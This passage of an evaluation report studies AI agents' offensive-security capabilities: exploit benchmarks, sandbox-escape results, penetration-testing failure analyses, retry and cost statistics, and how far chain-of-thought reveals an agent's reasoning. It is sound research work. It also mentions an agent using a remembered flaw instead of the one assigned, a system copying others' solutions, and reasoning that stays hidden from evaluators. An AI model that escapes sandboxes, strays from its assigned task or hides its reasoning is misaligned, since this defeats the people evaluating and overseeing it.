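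The plan that experts dismissed is harder to classify. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* describes KAIST researchers' own exploit for the same flaw, the second valid entry in Google's V8 exploit competition. Mythos Preview could have learned from such material what the flaw was and one way to exploit it. The more reliable method appears to be new, and the evidence for that is Lee's knowledge of the field. He is well qualified to say so, but nobody can search everything that went into the model's training.

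Calif, a security company, describes a similar case involving QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Claude could already write to memory and needed a way to read it. It built one using a part of QEMU that none of the published attacks Calif had reviewed used for this purpose, but Calif names only three such attacks, too few to show that the idea was original. Claude worked out the method, but a person had told it to "investigate turning the write to a read".

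The same model can recall known flaws and find new ones. GPT-6 Astra plainly relied on recall when it used a V8 flaw it remembered instead of the one it was assigned. It didn't recall the two unreported vulnerabilities it found, though the methods it used to find them may have been familiar. Evaluators therefore need to ask what a model recalled in each run.

### What practitioners saw over longer runs

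Practitioners often give agents more time than benchmarks do, and some publish the results. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, on QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. According to Starlog, he gave the agents a vulnerability report, debugging and compiling tools, and versions of QuickJS with progressively stronger defences. They could submit an exploit, see whether it crashed or worked, and try again.

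For one of the hardest versions, GPT-5.2 needed more than three hours and 50 million tokens, according to Starlog. That is 20 times the token limit in the UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag study. The finished exploit avoided the part of memory that one of the defences was guarding. This suggests the agent understood what the defence checked, but with 50 million tokens it could also have tried many other routes first. Heelan's published files include the agents' work logs, so other researchers can look for the rejected attempts.

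Calif gave Claude a much less specific task. It pointed the model to Apple's security notes for a new version of macOS and asked it to make a to-do list of the flaws, pick the most interesting ones and write an exploit for each. Calif's researchers then went to the gym. Claude listed the flaws, ranked them and reproduced two that involved file sharing. Working through dozens of candidates is a form of brute-force search, but this search was deliberate, because the ranking let Claude start with the flaws most likely to matter and the list let it keep track of which ones it had already tried.

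The reasoning behind an exploit is harder to attribute when a person and an agent work on it together. Cyber Security News' *Researcher Uses Claude Opus to Build a Working Chrome Exploit Chain* describes a researcher who used Claude Opus to attack V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Many desktop programs, including Slack and Discord, bundle their own copy of Chrome's code and often update it weeks or months late, so attackers can study the patch while the programs are still vulnerable. The result shows what the researcher and the agent could do together. If the researcher stepped in whenever the agent started repeating itself, the finished exploit would look just as systematic as one the agent had produced alone. Only the full log, including the researcher's prompts, would show the difference.

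Matt Suiche, another security researcher, had his agent, Twinkle, write its own account. In July 2026, Bruce Dang of Calif publicly suggested that Suiche try Twinkle on a challenge connected with MIE, an Apple memory defence. Twinkle ran on the Chinese model Kimi K3 and spent five days trying to exploit the kernel. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Twinkle, 2026) describes the outcome as more revealing about AI-driven exploitation than any success could be, which implies that the attempt failed.

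The failed attempt lasted five days, 60 times as long as an ExploitGym task. An account of it is valuable because companies mostly publicise successes. But a model wrote this account afterwards, and it may have left out repeated commands or turned a series of guesses into a tidy argument. Readers would need to compare it with the transcript before treating it as a record of how the agent worked.

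## What do transcripts of penetration tests show?

In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the agent starts with a known flaw and must work out how to exploit it. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and the tester often starts with little more than a network address and a goal. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into gathering information, finding possible ways in, gaining access, and using that access to get more privileges or reach other machines. Testers look broadly at first, then pursue a promising route in depth. They must keep deciding whether to carry on, look further or go back.

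AI agents running penetration tests get feedback that is hard to interpret. According to *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a failed attack doesn't prove that the route is wrong, and an apparent success may lead nowhere. The clue that matters may have turned up dozens of steps earlier. Anyone reading the transcript has the same difficulty. If an agent tries a second list of passwords after the first fails, that may be sensible persistence or random retry, depending on what other routes it had already seen.

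### Two hundred failed runs

Deng and colleagues examined 200 transcripts of failed runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing systems. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two researchers labelled the failures independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They separated runs where the agent had the right idea but carried it out badly from runs where it had adequate tools and knowledge but planned badly. The run counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

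| Problem | What went wrong | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Missing tool or incorrect command | 52 | 26% |
| Execution | Misread output or gap in knowledge | 32 | 16% |
| Planning | Forgotten findings | 36 | 18% |
| Planning | Premature commitment | 32 | 16% |
| Planning | Endless reconnaissance | 24 | 12% |
| Planning | Completed stages that the agent failed to connect | 24 | 12% |

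An agent with an execution problem may name a workable attack and then type a malformed command. It scores zero even though some of its reasoning was sound. Better tools can often fix this problem. The PentestGPT system solved 27% of 104 web-security tasks at first, and 38% after Deng and colleagues gave it the missing documentation for its tools.

The planning problems are harder to fix. An agent may find a password early on and forget it by the time it reaches the login page. Premature commitment means going deep into one route without looking around first, and it can easily turn into brute force. On one practice machine, PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them, but never considered another way past the login. Endless reconnaissance is the opposite mistake. The agent keeps collecting information and never tries an attack, though its transcript can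 look methodical.

The mix of failures depends on task length. Execution problems accounted for 68% of failures on the web tasks, which typically take one to three steps. Planning problems accounted for 79% on GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines that requires five to ten steps. The overall split of 42% to 58% therefore partly reflects which tasks Deng and colleagues sampled. Both they and the UK AI Security Institute, in its hand-read sample, read only failures, so we don't know how often successful agents committed early and happened to choose the right route.

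Deng and colleagues think the planning problems all arise because agents can't tell whether a route needs three more steps or thirty. When they added an explicit estimate of difficulty, planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while execution failures stayed at 42%. The 27% and 42% make sense if both are shares of the original number of failures, since shares of the remaining failures would add up to 100%, not 69%.

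Other studies of failed runs found similar problems. For *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), more than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs, mostly from systems running DeepSeek v3.2. In tests that involved a publicly known flaw, the agent identified the flaw but failed to build a working attack in about 57% of runs. When the agent had to combine several flaws, it stalled before completing the chain in 83% of runs. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) examined failed runs by VulnBot, one of the five systems in Deng and colleagues' study. The agents declared success too early, lost track of which machine they were using, missed signals in long outputs or reran fixed routines. None of the runs failed because the agents ran out of rounds.

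### How agents differ from skilled testers

In *AEGIS* (2026), Tung, Shi and colleagues at the Singapore Armed Forces compared agents' decisions with those of skilled testers. They ran Cochise, a specialised penetration-testing system, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, on a training network of 46 machines. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three runs of between 2 and 5.5 hours. Both mapped the network, but Cochise never gained access to a machine. OpenHands gained access to one in every run but never moved on to a second.

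According to Tung and colleagues, skilled testers usually try an attack when they are unsure whether it will work, whereas the agents assumed that it wouldn't. Cochise rejected one attack because the software's version number didn't match, although an attack can work despite a mismatch. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly tended to declare flaws unexploitable after a short look. Skilled testers also explore broadly before they commit, but Cochise kept working on minor flaws in a web server instead of examining other machines, and OpenHands scanned only one part of the internal network.

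Testers also prepare for problems they can foresee. OpenHands lost its connection eight times in the three runs. Each time, it repeated the original attack and went back to exploring without first setting up a more stable connection. This counts as random retry, even though the attack restored access every time.

No human testers worked on the same network, so the researchers based the comparison on their own experience of what experts do. They don't show that the attack Cochise rejected would have worked. Infrastructure problems ended every run, so the agents might otherwise have got further. Both agents remembered their findings during reconnaissance, and Tung and colleagues suggest that current models may no longer forget the way models in earlier studies did.

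*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were better at systematically listing possible targets and attacking several at once, but they raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical interfaces. Agents therefore don't always narrow their search too early. The scaffold probably matters, since the paper's own system, ARTEMIS, can start as many sub-agents as it needs, while a single agent has to leave one route to explore another.

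### What agents do when a hypothesis fails

An agent that commits too early can still recover if it changes course when the evidence goes against it. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) use the term fixation for an agent that keeps varying an unsuccessful tactic without changing its broader approach. In September 2026, they reported fixation in all three stalled runs they had reviewed. The runs used an open model, Kimi K2.5, in an older version of PentestGPT. A person typed in the commands but made none of the decisions.

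In one run, the agent spent about six rounds on variations of the same route to administrator rights. In another, it found a file whose name was the password, but tried the decoy text inside the file and then guessed passwords for about ten rounds. In the third, it repeated analysis it had already done, then mistook part of a web address for a position in memory and traced it in a debugger until the run ended. Someone who read only the end of that transcript could easily take it for careful reasoning about memory layout.

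Three runs can show that fixation happens, but not how common it is. If only half of all stalled runs involved fixation, all three runs in a random sample would still show it one time in eight. These runs also came from one model and one scaffold, and two were on the same machine. Stalls and fixation are also hard to separate, because Lovelace and colleagues call a run stalled if the agent makes no new finding and tries no meaningfully different approach for a sustained period, and such an agent will usually meet the definition of fixation too. They say that three stalls can't establish a general cause.

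Claude Opus 4.8, in a newer version of PentestGPT that works without a person, solved the same machines in every valid run. Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so it's unclear which made the difference. Three exploratory runs with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target failed in another way. Each run used 56 to 59 tasks, almost all for listing or testing parts of the system. The final records of two runs contained no attempted attacks, and the third contained four, none of which gained access.

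Forgetting doesn't seem to have caused this endless reconnaissance. Opus 5 never repeated a task with the same objective, but kept asking smaller questions about the same two services. PentestGPT's developers had seen the same pattern in their own run, so their scaffold may encourage it. Lovelace and colleagues tried giving agents a record of what they had already explored, and it didn't improve results. However, the Opus 4.8 runs in that experiment showed no sign of the lost findings that such a record is meant to prevent.

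*CTFExplorer*, by Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026), records hypotheses as the agent works. It runs 40 vulnerable web services at once and lets the agent choose which to attack. With each submission, the agent must rate its progress on a five-level scale, from identifying a service to demonstrating harm. The agent also labels its evidence as an observation, hypothesis, confirmed finding, working attack or demonstrated harm. In one mode, it must name the earlier finding that led to the new one, which produces a graph of its reasoning. The graph shows whether a hypothesis led to later findings, although the agent assigns the labels itself.

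The accompanying scaffold sends a series of short-lived agents to each service, and each agent passes on its findings and failed attempts to the next. In tests of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved services took between 1.2 and 1.9 agents on average, while dead ends took between 3.8 and 9.3. Rani and colleagues conclude that the system responds to uncertainty by starting more agents, without sufficiently revising earlier hypotheses. However, part of the difference in agent counts results from the scaffold's stopping rule, because the series stops when an agent finds the flag and otherwise continues until it reaches a limit or the scaffold gives up. It is also unclear what "solved" means, since Rani and colleagues count 22 to 25 services as solved by GPT-5.2 in this analysis but report only seven correct flags for it in the main results.

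One successful series shows that late recovery is possible. The first GPT-5.2 agent suspected a flaw and the second confirmed it. The next two worked out which inputs a filter was blocking, and the fifth tried the common ways around it and failed. A separate LLM, acting as a critic, then suggested several untried techniques, and the sixth agent succeeded with one of them. This looks like hypothesis-driven debugging, but much of the discipline came from the scaffold, which made each agent record its failures and brought in the critic.

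### Turning transcripts into diagrams

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, August 2026) combines many transcripts into a diagram of an agent's typical behaviour. An LLM first sorts the commands and their outputs into categories, merges categories that mean the same thing, and labels every step. An algorithm then merges points in the runs that tend to lead to similar behaviour. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states connected by arrows, where each arrow is marked with the probability that the run will follow it next.

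Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried this on 12 vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs on each by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent started with an ordinary account and had 20 turns to gain administrator rights, so the experiment covered only one stage of a penetration test. On one machine, the agent found a setting that would let it take over. It used the setting immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the other 70%, though all the observed paths eventually led to success. A single transcript could not have shown that the agent usually explored more than it needed to. The diagram doesn't explain this habit, and the researchers say they don't know exactly what caused it.

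Full diagrams can be too large to read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced the diagrams for two other machines from 57 and 41 states to seven each by removing or merging parts. In one case, a merged group included a step that mattered for success. Like the command types in *RevengeBench*, the categories don't show whether a command tested a prediction.

With step-by-step hints drawn from the diagrams, the small model Ministral 14B succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, compared with one of 60 without hints. But these runs were on the same 12 machines, so the hints may have given the model solutions rather than a general strategy. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and have not yet tested whether the diagrams help human readers.

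### Measuring the search

Other researchers summarize a search with a few numbers. *ZERO-APT* (2026) gives formulas for how often agents repeat actions and how often backtracking works. Peng and colleagues describe a score for how similar an agent's reasoning is across runs.

| Measure | Definition | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Backtrack rate | How often an agent leaves its current route for another | Leaving too early also raises it |
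| Backtrack success rate | Successful backtracks ÷ all backtracks | Some systems count a change of plan, others a retried command |
| Repeat attempt rate | Steps that repeat an action ÷ all steps | A repeated action may be a planned test |
| Redundancy rate | Repeated observations ÷ all observations | New observations may serve the same failed idea |
| Exploration efficiency | Targets solved ÷ targets explored | It depends on how hard the targets are |
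| Reasoning Similarity Score | Similarity of the reasoning sequences in separate runs, with 1 the most alike | An agent that always gets stuck in the same way scores highly |

The similarity score uses dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even if one moves faster than the other. Two runs can therefore score as similar when they follow the same line of reasoning at different speeds. Peng and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that decisions are stable, which doesn't necessarily mean they are good.

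Deng and colleagues used the backtrack rate to compare the original PentestGPT with their new version, which estimates difficulty and abandons routes that look too hard. On 13 practice machines, the rate rose from 8% to 34%, and the average number of steps before a change of route fell from 12.4 to 5.1. The new version took full control of up to 12 of the machines. More backtracking isn't always better, though. In tuning runs with GPT-4o, raising the penalty for difficult routes increased the backtrack rate from 12% to 51%. Task completion rose from 68.4% to a peak of 73.8%, at a backtrack rate of 34%, then fell to 69.8%. On the one machine it never solved, the new version gave up on an unfamiliar communication format after three failed attempts, although the format was the right place to look.

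Li and colleagues dispute the new version's high scores, saying that it searched the internet for other people's solutions. When they told it not to and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten machines released in 2026, it completed 36.2% of the subtasks and didn't take full control of any machine. The lower score weakens the case that more backtracking produced the successes, but it doesn't show how much copied solutions contributed to the original results, because the machines and model were different and Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system.

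The exploration efficiency figures also need checking. Rani and colleagues report 64.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, far above the other models, but their results table lists 11 correct flags from 40 explored services for it, which is 27.5% by their definition.

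## Can more attempts make up for weak reasoning?

An agent that gets stuck on the wrong approach may still succeed if someone runs it again. Language models generate text partly at random, so the next run may start with a better approach. Rerunning helps only if the agent has some chance of success on each attempt. An evaluator can also give the agent a longer run or show it what went wrong last time, and these options can have quite different effects.

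If k attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An evaluator doesn't know p, and putting the observed success rate into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use the standard estimator, which avoids the problem. Suppose an agent makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain at least one success:

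pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 3 of 12 runs succeed, there are C(12, 5) = 792 possible sets of five runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/792, or 84%, whereas putting the 25% success rate into the simpler formula gives 76%. The evaluator then averages the estimates across tasks.

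### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each solve 5% of tasks on the first attempt. Agent A has a 5% chance on every task. Agent B has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Each agent stops trying a task once it has solved it.

| Attempts allowed per task | A: tasks solved | A: runs per solved task | B: tasks solved | B: runs per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
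| 1 | 5% | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 | 33% | 25 |
| 30 | 79% | 20 | 48% | 41 |
| 100 | 99% | 20 | 50% | 110 |

One attempt isn't enough to tell the agents apart. After 100 attempts, A has solved almost all the tasks, while B has levelled off at half and uses more and more of its runs on tasks it will never solve.

B's plateau means that B lacks something half the tasks require, which could be reasoning, knowledge, a tool or the willingness to do the task. A's steady rise is even weaker evidence about its method. A might be guessing among 20 equally likely values, or it might be reasoning carefully from a starting hypothesis that is right one time in 20. Both would produce the same curve, so telling them apart would require reading the transcripts.

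Too few runs can also make a hard task look impossible. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten in a row. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) guards against mistaking luck for ability by counting a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solve it. The model in this example would meet that standard only 2% of the time, so the rule excludes most lucky successes, but it also excludes tasks that a model would probably solve at least once in 100 attempts.

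Wei and colleagues measured how the scores of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, changed with repeated attempts on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Going from one attempt to ten raised the scores considerably, though each extra attempt added less than the one before. When the researchers trained the model heavily on 33 of its own successful transcripts, it did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks but worse when it had many attempts, because its solutions had become more alike.

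Retrying also requires a target that allows it. An attacker can test a copy of a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. For targets like the login page, Wei and colleagues set k to 1.

### Did ExploitBench's models run out of turns?

Lee and Brumley attribute the public models' stalled runs to weak reasoning rather than the 300-turn limit, because those runs often had turns left and Mythos Preview completed exploits within the same limit. They also note that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, which they consider consistent with a limit on reasoning.

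The number of turns needed can't grow tenfold with each tier, because five steps would then take at least 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 turns, and Mythos Preview climbed all five tiers within 300. In Lee and Brumley's own table, it first earned credit at Tier 5 after an average of 63 turns, at Tier 3 after 139 and at Tier 2 after 206, so the total grew by a factor of 2.2 and then 1.5. These averages leave out runs that never reached the tier, so the typical number of turns may be higher, but the table doesn't support tenfold growth. Even if the number did grow that fast, that would be a reason to expect agents to run out of turns.

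The unused turns are better evidence. They suggest that a higher turn limit alone would not have helped those runs. They do not suggest that the model had reached the limit of its reasoning, since some models stopped early. Coaching helped GPT-5.5 build primitives inside the sandbox on nine more flaws. The Codex scaffold helped it do so on seven more, at about a fifth of the cost per run. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent weakness in reasoning therefore depended on the scaffold.

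Lee and Brumley's explanation is more convincing for the sandbox escape, where coaching made little difference. GPT-5.5 escaped on one flaw with coaching and two without, while Opus 4.7 escaped on one with coaching and none without. Opus 4.7 had 123 uncoached runs, three for each flaw. If each run had a 5% chance of success, all 123 would fail only about one time in 550.

Using up a budget is also only weak evidence that the budget caused the failure. Raising the budget is a more direct test. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed, but that doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate.

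### Longer runs

Wang and colleagues ran two models on ExploitGym for up to six hours per task, instead of the two hours used in the main test. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within 30 minutes and finished with 16. Mythos Preview had 127 after two hours and 204 after six, and its total was still rising. It produced 157 in the main test, so its results for the same time limit can differ by 30 exploits, but 204 is well above both figures.

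Time therefore limited Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.6 lacked something that four more hours couldn't supply. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to sustained reasoning. The experiment allowed only one attempt per task, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would have gained more from fresh starts.

The same model did benefit from extra time on the smaller programs in Fujiwara and colleagues' capture-the-flag study. When the researchers doubled the limit from one hour to two, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 went from solving 11 of the 28 tasks to solving 16, and Codex with GPT-5.3 went from 16 to 23. The hardest heap and kernel tasks remained unsolved. The researchers reran the tasks that agents had failed, so some of the gain may have come from the new attempts rather than the extra time. Even so, the one-hour results clearly understated what both agents could do.

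In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reported its tests of agents with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

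McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, found that all ten models they examined on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But they set a low threshold, counting a model as still improving if it gained at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the ten may have had little left to gain.

A run may be longer because the task requires more work, not because the agent used more trial and error. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. This is true even of the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that longer tasks require more work at minimum. A small token budget therefore cuts off these tasks first, however well the agent reasons.

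A larger token budget greatly increases a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimates that the horizon of leading models at 80% reliability rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, in which the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

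A stronger model can also solve hard tasks with a small token budget. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, within 2.5 million tokens. Earlier models needed far larger budgets to approach that level. The success rates don't show whether the newer models reasoned better or knew more.

### Starting again or learning from failure

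An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches outside cybersecurity. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, one run of 30 million tokens solved 67.3% of tasks on average, while ten runs of 3 million each solved 70.1%. On Terminal-Bench, splitting 10 million tokens the same way raised the average from 65.7% to 72.0%.

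With smaller total budgets, the ten short runs did worse than the long one, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench when its budget was split. The trend is tentative because McFadyen and colleagues had only six models for this comparison, but it fits the idea that better models can recover within a run and have less need to start again.

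Feedback can matter more than the number of attempts. For eight of their hardest tasks, Fujiwara and colleagues gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. Success per attempt across the two agents rose from 2% to 26%, which led to five new solves. If the tasks were equally hard, an agent without the logs would need about 15 independent attempts to have a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26).

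If the tasks weren't equally hard, retries might never match it. Suppose the agents had a 16% chance on one task and no chance on the other seven, which also averages 2% across the eight. Even unlimited retries would solve only one task in eight, or 12.5%.

The 2% baseline is shaky because, with three attempts per agent on each task, it would amount to one success in 48 runs. The logs also contained work the agents could reuse, which may explain part of the improvement. Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the new solves to corrected strategies. If they are right, the agents could learn from reading about a failure afterwards, even though some had kept repeating it at the time.

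Wei and colleagues found a similar advantage with their much weaker model. After each failed run, the model read the transcript and rewrote its instructions for the next attempt. This worked better than the same number of fresh starts and needed only one extra call to the model each time. The baseline agent solved 58% of 36 tasks from a high-school competition on its first attempt. With less than $36 of computing, the best strategy improved on that by more than 40%, which means a success rate of at least 81%. Because the best strategy had several attempts and the baseline had one, this gain combines the benefits of feedback and retrying.

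Telling an agent only that its answer is wrong helps less reliably. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers, with or without being told whether each was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submissions raised success by 16.0 percentage points with this feedback and 12.7 without it. On Terminal-Bench, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The scaffold stopped a run if an LLM judge found three consecutive answers equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 31.0% of runs ended this way and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. In the runs that ended in repetition, the models had been told their answers were wrong and had tokens left, but kept submitting essentially the same answer. A few might have tried something different on the next attempt, but most would probably not have succeeded with just a larger token budget. On Terminal-Bench, 21.0% of runs ended in repetition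 and 13.2% ran out of tokens, so the budget mattered more there.

### What a success costs

If retries are cheap enough, an attacker may not care whether the agent reasons well. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI expected this cost to fall at first as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then to rise as more money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations found this pattern on difficult tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

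Looking only at successful runs can give a misleading impression of cost, so the last column below shows each model's cost per success, including the cost of failed runs. This is the model's average cost per ExploitGym task multiplied by the 898 tasks and divided by its number of successes. Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Successes | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success, including failures |
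|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $1,435 |

Including the cost of failed runs completely reverses the order. GLM-5.1 had the cheapest successful runs, but it failed so often that each success cost more than five times as much as one from GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 saved money by giving up early. It produced about half as many exploits as Opus 4.6, at a third of the cost per success.

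On easier tasks, a cheap model can close much of the gap with a stronger one by making more tool calls. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks, with a limit of $2.10 per run. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.1% of runs with an average of 21 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, succeeded in 86.4% with an average of 145. Claude Fable 5 refused every task and GPT-5.6 Sol refused most, so the test provides little evidence of how efficiently those newer models would work.

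Kassianik and colleagues give a cost per solved task of $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. They appear to have divided the cost of all three runs by the average number of tasks solved in one run, which makes the figures three times too high by Irregular's definition. The $94.58 total for Claude Opus 4.8 supports this reading. If it covered only one run per task, the average for the 39 tasks would be $2.43, which is more than the limit allowed. Dividing by all the successful runs instead gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

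The last few successes also cost much more than the average. With a limit of $0.80 per run, DeepSeek v4 Flash would have succeeded in 76.1% of runs, at $0.34 per success. Raising the limit to $2.10 added about 12 successes and $18.45 in total cost, or roughly $1.50 for each additional success.

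## Can the labels, and the agent's own account, be trusted?

Any claim that an agent reasoned systematically depends on its transcript and can be wrong for two reasons. The transcript may not show the reasoning behind the agent's actions, or the reader may mislabel the reasoning it does show.

### What the transcript leaves out

An agent's message can contain reasoning that the model writes before it answers, commentary for the user, and a tool call. People outside the company that built the model often can't read the reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, any reasoning text that its Claude models return is a summary, and a setting can remove it. The message also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back to the model in longer conversations. An evaluator's log may therefore contain the full reasoning in a form the evaluator can't read.

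*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists what six companies showed developers of their models' reasoning in March 2026. OpenAI and Google returned summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned the raw text. The paper also lists Anthropic as returning raw text, using Claude Opus 4 as the example, but this conflicts with Anthropic's documentation. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon, supports Anthropic's documentation, since it tells customers to contact their account team if they want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models. The guide also says that the first few lines of the returned text are more detailed than the rest, and that the summarising model's instructions may change. Two transcripts from different months could therefore look different even if the model reasoned in the same way.

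Sometimes the summary of a model's hidden reasoning is empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 human-rights cases with three prompts. The model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens per case on hidden reasoning, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt. An agent's commentary can be missing too. B5, the model in the UK AI Security Institute's study that left most of its commentary empty, used about as many tokens for hidden reasoning as for visible output, so the missing commentary wasn't evidence that it had stopped reasoning.

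Even the raw text may leave out some of a model's reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on artificial reasoning problems accompanied by meaningless filler text. The filler raised some models' accuracy by as much as 13 percentage points. It contained nothing about the problem, so these models must have done useful work that doesn't appear in the text. The experiment doesn't show how much of a long exploit an agent could work out this way.

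### Do the stated reasons drive the action?

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours that answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then check whether its stated reasoning mentions that influence.

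Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a model switched its answer, it acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an evaluator who sees only the final text or the commentary would miss most of them.

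A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of its reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from experiments on small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An agent might likewise omit the source of an idea but accurately describe how it tested the idea. Multiple-choice questions also differ from agent tasks, in which each action produces a result that the agent has to respond to.

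In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested directly whether an agent's written reasoning affects its actions. Their agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent was occasionally told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work this out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning. Filler of the same length did not reproduce the benefit, although it did in some of Baherwani and colleagues' tests.

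The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had each model write its reasoning for both, and swapped the two texts. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. With their own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file in any pair. The written reasoning therefore strongly affected the action, even when it contradicted the history.

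When the file's lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the action in just one pair, so the agents seem to have followed the overall plan in the text rather than each stated fact. The result is also limited because both models are small and the task is far simpler than writing an exploit.

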